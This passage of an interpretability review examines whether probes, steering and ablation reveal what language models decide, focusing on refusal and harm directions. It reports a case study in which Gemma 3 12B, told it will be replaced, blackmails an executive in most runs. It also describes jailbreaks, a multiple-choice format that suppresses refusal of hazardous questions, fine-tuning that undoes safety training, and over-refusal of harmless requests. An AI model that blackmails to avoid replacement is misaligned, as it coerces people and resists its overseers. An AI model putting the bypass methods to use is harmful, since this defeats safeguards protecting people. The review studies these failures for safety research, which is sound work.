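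Finally, they removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipping for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

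Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model honest. These features push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true, which isn't a decision to deceive.

Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, more than ablating the 16 shared features did. But the features that best match the probe's weights can't be assumed to account for this effect. Ranking features by gradient, which measures sensitivity to tiny changes, was no better, since ablating the top 16 flipped only 5.4% of answers. Ablating 16 features chosen for how much they contributed to the probe's readings, taking into account how active they were, flipped 17.6%. A probe can therefore help to find the features that affect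 behaviour, but its weights alone are a poor guide to them.

The researchers did not use a logistic probe because the features with the largest weights changed almost completely as they varied the regularisation, even though accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the probe's top 30 features and those of the unregularised probe was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Equally accurate probes can rely on quite different features, so there may be no single set of features that an accurate probe relies on. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

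### When the mean difference fails too

Steering with the mean difference doesn't always solve the problem, as a study of gambling decisions shows, so noise cancellation can't be the only cause. People tend to take more risks after losing money on paper than after a loss has been settled, a pattern economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B. They computed the mean difference across 756 matched pairs of prompts, where a gain or loss was still open in one prompt and settled in the other. This direction distinguished open outcomes from settled ones on new prompts, including prompts written by a different model.

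They then steered along it while the model chose how much to bet and how much risk to take. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or away from it, so the small changes look like the effect of disturbing the model rather than controlling its bets. Even without steering, the difference between the two readings in a pair of prompts barely predicted the difference between the two bets, with a correlation of 0.07.

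This is weaker evidence of a gap than it first seems, because the language models in the study did not reproduce the human pattern, so there may have been no effect for the direction to control. About a quarter of the answers were also unusable, partly because steering disrupted their format. The direction seems to have tracked a fact about the prompt that had little influence on the bet. The study therefore did not find a decision, and adjusting for covariance would not have changed that.

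Later computation can also weaken the effect of a direction that carries the right concept. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the effect of a small push as a product of three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output. Responsiveness is how readily the concept's words can become more likely in the current context, and it is low when they are almost impossible or already almost certain. Alignment is whether the change favours those words over others. Because the factors multiply, a low value of one can weaken the effect even when the other two are high. In tests of 50 concepts on four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely.

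Capacity helps to explain why probes often steer poorly. The model's output was sensitive to only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in its activations, and those directions varied with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the high-capacity directions. Median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned evidently helped with detection but had little effect on the output, and most of it was not needed for accurate detection.

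They measured success by whether the model wrote words associated with a concept, which is simpler than making a different choice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly ties success to whether a direction favours the right words when the model converts it into token scores. A concept can be present in the activations even if its direction doesn't do this.

### What a poor steering direction can still read

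It would be easy to conclude that a probe whose direction steers badly is not reading anything the model uses. A small change to the heartbeat example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that a model holds a state s, equal to 3 when it is going to refuse and −3 when it is going to comply. The first coordinate of the activation contains s plus some noise n, which is never larger than 2 in either direction. The second coordinate contains a tenth of the same noise:

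h = (s + n, n/10)

The model refuses whenever the first coordinate is positive. The noise is too small to change the sign, so s determines the action and is the operative decision.

A probe with weights (1, −10) gives the reading (s + n) − n = s, which is exactly the decision. But a push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the first coordinate by only about 0.1, because nearly all of the push goes into the coordinate that holds the noise. When n is zero, turning a refusal into compliance takes a push of about 30 against the probe's direction, compared with just over 3 along the first coordinate. A researcher who stopped at a push of 10 would see no effect and might wrongly dismiss the probe.

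The failed test would show that the probe's direction is a poor tool for changing the model. The evidence against the probe would be stronger if the researcher had also steered along the mean difference, which in this example points along the first coordinate, and still seen no effect. Walsh and Barkett's result, despite its other weaknesses, is therefore more informative than the failure of a covariance-adjusted probe.

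Some researchers have hoped that measuring the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that produces it could replace steering tests. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe separated these from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the mean difference made it refuse less often. When the researchers built a direction for detecting invented things and a direction for refusing from the model's output vocabulary, the two had a cosine of only 0.12.

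The angle between the detecting and refusing directions was a poor indicator of whether detection affected refusal. Two directions that each detected invented things almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there was no single detection direction to measure from. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low cosine of 0.20 between its detecting and refusing directions, yet it refused every question about invented things and still answered the real ones. The distinction between real and invented things must have affected its output in a way that the angle did not reveal.

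## What steering and ablation experiments can prove

To learn what a model acts on, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to the output, because neither a probe's accuracy nor its angle to another direction shows this. They can add a direction, remove it, or replace its value in one run with its value from another. These experiments test different things, and any of them can give misleading results.

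### Adding, removing and swapping

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a refusal, and removing it tests whether the model needs it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction largely passed both tests. Wang and colleagues expect the same of any direction that reliably controls a behaviour.

A direction can pass both the steering and ablation tests without being the operative decision. A train needs fuel to reach Leeds, and more fuel will take it further, but the points on the track determine whether it goes to Leeds or York. If a signaller sets the points as they were for a train that went to York, this train will go to York too.

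A swap applies the same test to a model. Suppose that the model refuses in run A and complies in run B, and that u is a direction of length 1. The researcher replaces the activation in run B with

h_B + (h_A·u − h_B·u)u

Run B now has run A's reading along u and is otherwise unchanged. If that reading is the operative decision, run B should end in refusal, and the opposite swap should make run A end in compliance. Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching, or an interchange intervention.

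An operative decision is a state whose value determines the action. The swap comes closest to testing for one because the researcher changes that value and checks whether the action follows. The size of the change also comes from the model's own runs, whereas a researcher who steers can keep increasing the steering strength until the behavior changes.

The toy model of the burglary requests shows the difference. The model refused the ordinary request, (3, 1), and answered the novelist's, (3, −1). Steering the novelist's request along the probe's direction caused a refusal after a push of about 3.2. The two requests' readings along that direction differ by only 0.63, so swapping in the ordinary request's reading turns (3, −1) into (3.6, −0.8), and the model still answers. Swapping b alone turns it into (3, 1), and the model refuses. The swap therefore reveals that the probe is mixed, which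 steering did not.

It does so only because these two requests share the same cue. If the researcher had paired the refused request with an ordinary answered one, (−3, −1), swapping the probe's reading would have changed both the cue and the decision, and the model would have refused. The best pairs therefore differ in what the model does and in as little else as possible.

### A model that blackmails in some runs

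A 2026 case study of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used runs that are close to this ideal. The model plays an AI assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time at a temperature of 1, it blackmails the executive in about two thirds of runs and otherwise writes only honest emails. Because the prompt never changes, a probe can't succeed by detecting differences between requests. The pre-generation activation is also the same in every run, so the runs differ only because tokens are chosen randomly as the model reasons.

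The researcher collected 83 runs with blackmail and a matched set without, and trained a probe at each of the model's 48 layers. When the model's reasoning first mentioned its leverage over the executive, no probe could reliably tell the two groups apart. By the end of the reasoning, the AUROC had reached about 0.74, with the best results around layer 19. But the runs contain different reasoning by then, and the case study does not compare the probe with predictions made from that text alone, so the probe may partly have recovered what the model had already written.

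The researcher then tried to prevent blackmail by steering against the mean difference between the two groups. Steering at each of three layers gave blackmail rates between 53% and 60%, compared with 67% without steering. But each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. Eight cases of blackmail in 15 runs, or 53%, are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

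In the ablation experiment, the researcher removed the direction at all 48 layers. Blackmail fell to 0%, but none of the 15 runs produced a coherent reply. They all repeated the same few junk tokens until they reached the length limit. Removing a random direction also broke the model in three of five attempts, so the breakdown is no evidence about the decision direction in particular.

Steering along a different direction at layer 16 did change the behaviour. To compute this direction, the researcher wrote 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation in a desperate tone and a calm tone.

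| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 67% to 13% is unlikely to be luck. If those rates are 10 and 2 cases out of 15 runs each, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise to 80% would be only two more cases, which could easily be chance. At strength 2, the calm direction left most replies coherent while random directions made them all incoherent, which suggests that the calm direction had a specific effect. But the researcher tested no random directions at strength 1, which gave the cleanest result. This matters because, in an earlier version of the experiment, steering against the decision direction seemed to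 reduce blackmail, but a random push of the same size then reduced it just as much.

The emotional and decision directions were about 75% aligned, yet only one of them had a clear effect. The author offers two explanations. The researcher steered along them at different layers and scales, which may account for the difference. Alternatively, the part of the emotional direction that the decision direction does not share may drive blackmail. That part is larger than "75% aligned" suggests. If the cosine is 0.75, a push of length 1 along the emotional direction moves the activation 0.75 along the decision direction and 0.66 at right angles to it. Steering along each of these parts separately, at the same layer and strength, would help distinguish the explanations. The author is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real but only about 50% confident in the emotional interpretation.

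Even if that interpretation is right, desperation would influence the decision without being the decision itself. A frightened person is more likely to lash out, but may still hold back. The case study included no swap, so it did not test whether either reading determines what the model does.

### How an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason

A large push can change behaviour by disrupting the model. Ablation can do this too, because it sets a reading to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Suppose that a reading is about 10 when the model refuses and 8 when it complies. Setting it to 0 changes it by about 10, when a change of about 2 would be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures each ablation as a dose and finds that some doses go well outside the natural range.

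A random direction is a weak comparison if the model is sensitive to many meaningful directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with other directions of the same length. In a Qwen model, the vector built for the task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.665 for a vector built for a different task. Beating the random direction therefore did not show that the vector was specific to the task. In a Llama model, none of the alternatives reproduced the effect, but the steering vector was much larger than the model's natural changes in activation, and steering at a natural size did almost nothing.

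Steering can also favour a particular word without changing the judgement behind it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, almost all the flipped answers went from "True" to "False", partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. But "True" answers also flipped more often, at 12% compared with 4% of "False" answers. A researcher can test whether steering favours a word by making "Yes" mean refusing in half of the prompts and helping in the other half. If steering makes "Yes" more likely in both halves, it is favouring the word rather than changing the model's choice.

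Swaps avoid some of these problems, but they can create an effect of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units,

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal passes through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

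Suppose that x is 1 in one run and 5 in another. Swapping h₃ into the first run gives (1, 0, 5), and the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing. Yet swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap looks like a complete success although it left h₃ alone. The direction picks up the difference between the runs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and writes half of it into h₂, which does.

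Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model was given sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it normally completed them with "Mary". The researchers swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to see whether the model would switch to "John". Replacing all the activations inside one MLP layer slightly strengthened its preference for "Mary". Replacing just one direction, which they had trained to have an effect, weakened that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the preference weakened by only 13.5%.

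In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They applied the same check to h₃ in the copying network. After they removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, the swap gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would have rejected the unit that carries the signal. But if the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction, so the check accepts both. Either way, it can't tell them apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They think it is real in GPT-2, where the coordinates belong to separate components.

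Wu and colleagues also point out that swaps in the MLP layers made the model give the other name at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a null result. They would regard a well-supported case as an interesting fact about the network's structure, and that may be right for someone studying what a network can do. But a claim about what the model decided in an ordinary run needs a route that the model uses in such runs.

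One check is to swap the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this swap as a reference because it involves no training and transfers only what the model itself computed. The paper shows that, for small changes, the effects of an activation's parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction.

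Training a direction to change the answer as much as possible tends to find such parts. In a small Qwen model judging a film review, swapping the whole state just before the output changed the answer exactly as much as changing the review did, while swapping one trained direction changed it almost three times as much. On another prompt, a trained direction at the last word had about half the effect of changing the whole input, although swapping the whole activation there had almost none. Most effects of this second kind were much smaller, with a median of 4%. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive that, in simple cases, swapping along a mean difference should not have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, which is reassuring for refusal research. But their comparison with a whole-state swap measures only the size of an effect, so it would not expose the misleading direction in the copying network,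 where both swaps give 5.

### How an intervention can fail for the wrong reason

Researchers can miss a real effect by steering at the wrong layer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) steered a 28-layer model towards a trait, one layer at a time, with the same direction and strength each time. Steering at any of the first 20 layers produced the trait in at most 2% of replies, compared with 98% at layer 26 and 8% at layer 28. A researcher who had tried only layers 5, 10 and 15 would have concluded that the direction had no effect.

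Steering strength also matters, and stronger steering can work less well. Another direction in the same study produced the trait in 94% of replies at layer 25 with a strength of 225. At a strength of 300, it produced the trait in only 14% of replies at layer 26 and 1% at layer 27, where the replies were also about half as long. Steering can also fail because it is too weak. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a slightly altered activation back towards a natural one, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. On this account, steering changes behaviour only if it is strong enough to move the activation into another bowl.

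Ablation can also fail because the model has more than one route to the same action. Suppose a model refuses if either of two signals is positive, and both are positive for a burglary request. Removing either signal alone changes nothing, so each would seem unused, but removing both would stop the refusal. This is one reason amnesic probing removes many directions instead of one.

Later layers can compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output from other prompts. In one example, after they did this at layer 18, the attention at layer 20 contributed more to the model's original answer than before, which partly compensated for the change. They also found that late MLP layers normally make the most likely word less likely, but do so less after an ablation, which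 further hides the ablation's effect.

Some compensation happens without a backup component. Models divide the residual stream by a number that grows with its size before they read it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that removing a component can shrink the stream, so this rescaling amplifies whatever remains. For example, suppose the stream is (4, 3), where the first coordinate favours refusal and one component supplies half of that coordinate. The stream's length is 5, so the rescaled value for refusal is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing the component leaves (2, 3), which has length 3.6, so the value falls to 0.55. It would have fallen to 0.4 if the model still divided by 5, so rescaling makes up for almost 40% of the loss.

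*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of what looks like repair after an ablation comes from opposition that was already present. Some components act as counterweights, opposing an answer more strongly when others support it more strongly. When an ablation removes some of that support, the opposition weakens too, so the answer changes less than expected. In the task with Mary and John, all seven attention heads that followed this pattern were counterweights. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that it did little in the intact model.

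### Controls for these errors

The appropriate control depends on how the experiment could have gone wrong:

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| Any large push would have had the same effect | Several random directions of equal size, and directions built for other tasks |
| The model no longer writes sensibly | A coherence check, with results counted among coherent replies |
| The push favours a word, not a choice | Prompts that reverse what each answer word means |
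| A trained direction opens a route the model does not use | A swap of the whole activation at the same place |
| The layer or strength was wrong | A range of layers and strengths chosen in advance |
| Other components back up or compensate | Removing or swapping several components together, and measuring how later layers respond |
| The intervention damages unrelated abilities | A limit on side effects, the same for every direction |
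| The intervention misses its target or changes other properties | Measurements of completeness and selectivity |

A coherence check has to suit the task. In the blackmail study, reading the replies was enough to reveal the gibberish. *Decodability is Not Causality* counted any answer of "True" or "False" as coherent. Such a check cannot detect an intervention that favours one of the two words.

Limits on side effects also need care, because a measurement can count the intended effect as a side effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model took away 5.7% but flipped more answers, so the larger effect was not due to a larger disturbance. Removing these shared features also changed the model's next-word probabilities about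 twice as much. This is hardly surprising, since the researchers measured those probabilities on the task itself, where a flipped answer is the intended effect. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by measuring side effects on unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check the intervention itself before looking at the model's behaviour. They train separate probes on other data and apply them to the altered activation. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed its target, and selectivity measures how little it changed another property:

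completeness = 1 − D(after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − D(after, before) / m

D is the distance between two sets of probabilities from a probe, and m is the largest distance possible, so both scores run from 0 to 1. Selectivity here is different from the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks. An intervention meant to change "comply" to "refuse" should give "refuse" a probability of 1. An intervention meant to remove the property should make the probabilities equal, and the distance then needs rescaling. The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

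They tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They intervened on whether the subject was singular or plural, and used the number of the other noun to measure selectivity. In the final layer, two closely related methods gave very different results:

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
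|---|---|---|---|
| Change the value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Remove the property (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Both methods relied on the same classifiers, so the gap comes from how the researchers used them. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does poorly because no natural sentence corresponds to its result. Changing "boy" to plural gives "boys", but removing its number gives no English word. Similarly, once a model has decided whether to refuse, it has no natural state without that decision. This is another reason to change a value rather than remove it, although part of the gap may arise because the checking probes were never trained on activations with the property removed. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its new method for changing values also achieved perfect completeness.

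The blackmail runs would suit a swap of this kind. A researcher could take the decision reading at the end of the reasoning in a blackmail run, put it into an honest run at the same point, and see whether the model now blackmails the executive. The reverse swap should prevent blackmail, and swaps of the same size along random directions should neither cause nor prevent it. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating in advance what result would count against the proposed mechanism. That would be difficult here because attention would still give the model access to its earlier reasoning, which might lead it back to its original choice. A failed swap at one position would be weak evidence against the reading, but success in both directions would support it much more strongly than an AUROC of 0.74 does.

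## Recognising harm without refusing, and refusing without recognising harm

Because harm and refusal usually coincide, a probe that detects harm can easily be mistaken for one that detects refusal. Suppose a model refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests and 20 of 500 harmless ones. A perfect harm detector would correctly predict whether the model refuses for 96% of the requests. It would be wrong on the 20 harmful requests the model didn't refuse and the 20 harmless ones it did, and only those 40 requests can show whether the probe detects harm or refusal.

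Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's activations can register harm in a request the model answers, and no harm in one it refuses.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because chat templates put fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. Both positions have access to the whole request, so in principle they could hold the same information. The researchers looked for a difference because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the closing markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those markers.

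They first located two groups of activations at each position, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which group the mismatches fell closer to:

| Mismatch | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
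| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refused at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, but found none where both the harmful instructions the model followed and the harmless ones it refused were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

The researchers raise another possible explanation for the second column in a blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The activations at the end of the prompt may also group by harmfulness, and the model may accept these harmful instructions because, by that point, it misrepresents them as harmless. The groups would look the same under either explanation, so the researchers turned to steering.

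The training examples matter as well as the position. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* computed a refusal direction from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so the direction affected refusal. Yet harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had readings like those of requests it answered, probably because the training examples, like those of Arditi and colleagues, did not separate refusal from harmfulness.

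### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. But steering along either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals could not show that the directions had different effects.

They therefore designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models answer harmful requests with words such as "No" or "Sorry" and harmless ones with words such as "Certainly". Steering should produce "Certainly" if it changes the model's judgement towards "harmful", and "No" if it merely triggers the usual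 language of refusal.

The researchers illustrate the results with requests to make a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | Towards "harmful" | Certainly |
| Cake | No | Towards "refuse" | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | Towards "harmless" | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | Towards "refuse" | No |

There is fairly strong evidence that steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm. Steering makes the model refuse a harmless request, and also makes it answer "Certainly" when asked whether that request could cause harm. A changed judgement explains both results, but a direction that only favoured the words of refusal would not.

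The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In the cake example, the answer stays "No" under steering. We would expect this if the direction left the model's judgement alone, but also if it changed the judgement and pushed so strongly towards the word "No" that the change never showed. In the bomb example, the steered model's answer literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. Steering more plausibly supplied a word of refusal than changed the model's view of bombs.

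A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that the "refusal rate" in the reply inversion task was the rate of "No" answers, and a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The reader thought this did not affect the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions, but might undermine the claim that the refusal direction mediates refusal.

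The researchers partly conceded this, saying that the term "refusal direction" mainly described what steering does, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. They also left open whether language models represent declining to answer at all or just produce those words. If the prompt did not dictate the two possible answers, they expected steering to make the model decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

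A better test would use answer words unconnected to refusal, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless. Steering along the harmfulness direction should still change the answer. Steering along the refusal direction should either leave the answer unchanged or make the model decline. If it changed "green" to "blue", the refusal direction would be affecting the model's judgement of harm.

Attempts to repeat the harmfulness finding have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. It also reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that result did not hold up in a comparison with random directions of the same size, where the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed the replies towards "safe". The evidence that a harm direction changes judgements is therefore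 stronger in some models than in others.

### How much of the model's judgement reaches refusal

Finding two directions does not show how they are connected. Reblitz-Richardson studied the connection in OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests. The swaps covered between 1 and 16 directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. For each swap, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the effect of a full swap it reproduced, on a reading of the model's moral judgement and on a refusal reading:

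| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Including more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow sense that something is harmful, and draws little on the broader moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong.

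This conclusion is tentative because the outcomes were readings, not actual refusals, and in one test OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests. The confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal, based on 42 pairs, also included zero. The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions carried 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

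Ablation showed a similar contrast between the two models. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly affected its moral judgements. Removing it from Llama reduced the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. Removing refusal from Llama might therefore also damage its recognition of wrongdoing, so it isn't safe to assume that the two are separate in every model.

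### A safeguard that reads harm

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to build a safeguard, Latent Guard. It classifies a request by which group its activation at the end of the instruction is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

The largest difference they highlight is for prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests. Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures are detection rates and don't measure false alarms. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and overall its performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard's.

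The persuasion result is good evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Qwen2 had complied with every one of these prompts, so a perfect detector of its refusals would have flagged none of them. Latent Guard caught three quarters of them, which was possible only because the activations still represented those prompts as harmful. For the quarter it missed, the persuasion may have affected recognition itself.

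The researchers also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the models' behaviour but barely changed their harmfulness readings. A reading that stays nearly the same when refusals turn into compliance can't be what determines whether the model refuses. The model's recognition of harm may have influenced refusal before the fine-tuning, which could have removed that influence but left the recognition intact. This is an advantage for a safeguard, because training a model to stop refusing does not necessarily disable a probe that detects harm.

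### Two ways to fail, and a way to train against them

A model that helps with a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and not refused. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these failures call for opposite remedies. The model needs more or better safety data if recognition is missing, but if it is intact, the developer has to repair the connection between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two failures. The researchers tried to do so with a probe but withdrew the result because they did not trust the measurement.

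Both failures seem to occur. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes unsafe replies in languages with little training data to a failure to act on harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a more varied picture when they examined prompts that had got past the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B. They took both readings at a late layer, before the model began its reply:

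| Type of attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| Rewords the request | Low | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

The persona attacks fit the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which the model recognises harm but does not refuse. The code attacks suppressed both the harm reading and the refusal reading. The reworded requests are the biggest problem for predicting refusals, because the model complied even though the refusal reading was high.

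Chua and colleagues also measured the readings over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For persona attacks and reworded requests, the harmfulness reading was now as high as for plainly harmful requests. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. This is a modest kind of recognition, because by then the reply already contains harmful text. The refusal reading was also high, although the model kept complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that this signal comes too late to change the reply. Alternatively, their refusal direction may partly measure something that accompanies refusals.

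Their training method, HARC, tries to make the two readings rise together. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, each at its own position, and let m be a target value. For a harmful prompt, the method penalises readings that fall short of the target:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The method penalises readings above zero on harmless prompts. It applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones as usual.

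In Llama-3.1-8B, HARC lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 43.0% to 9.2%. It also lowered wrongful refusals on one test of harmless requests from 10.9% to 3.5%, though they rose slightly on another, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered attack success to 15.7% but raised wrongful refusals on the first test to 23.9%. With HARC, the success rate of attacks disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal, and these prompts produce hardly any.

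HARC is short for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling", but the penalty is a sum of two separate terms, and neither reading depends on the other. A low penalty shows that both readings respond to harmful prompts, but not that recognising harm now makes the model refuse. To test that, a researcher could suppress the harmfulness reading in the trained model and see whether refusals fall.

The training also makes probes harder to interpret, because it moves the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the layers it targets. If the two readings always rise together, a probe for one will predict the other, and there will be fewer mismatches to help tell them apart. The improvement is also fragile, since an attacker with access to the model's weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

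### When a question's format prevents refusal

A model can refuse a question in one format and answer it in another. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options and rewording it where necessary, then asked Llama-3.1-8B each version ten times.

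The model often refused the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones, even for questions that it refused in most of the open-ended runs. It answered those correctly about as often as questions that it never refused. A good multiple-choice score is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but not of whether it would share that knowledge when asked directly.

The refusal reading changed along with the behaviour. At layer 11, the activations for the often-refused questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open-ended form, but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful requests about 0.34. A refusal probe should behave this way, since the hazardous topic was the same in both formats and only the response differed.

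Epifantsev and colleagues traced most of the effect to the instruction to reply with a single letter. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", because 99.5% of the model's open-ended refusals began that way and only 1.7% of its other replies did. For the often-refused questions, adding the letter instruction reduced this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

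They propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect on either probability.

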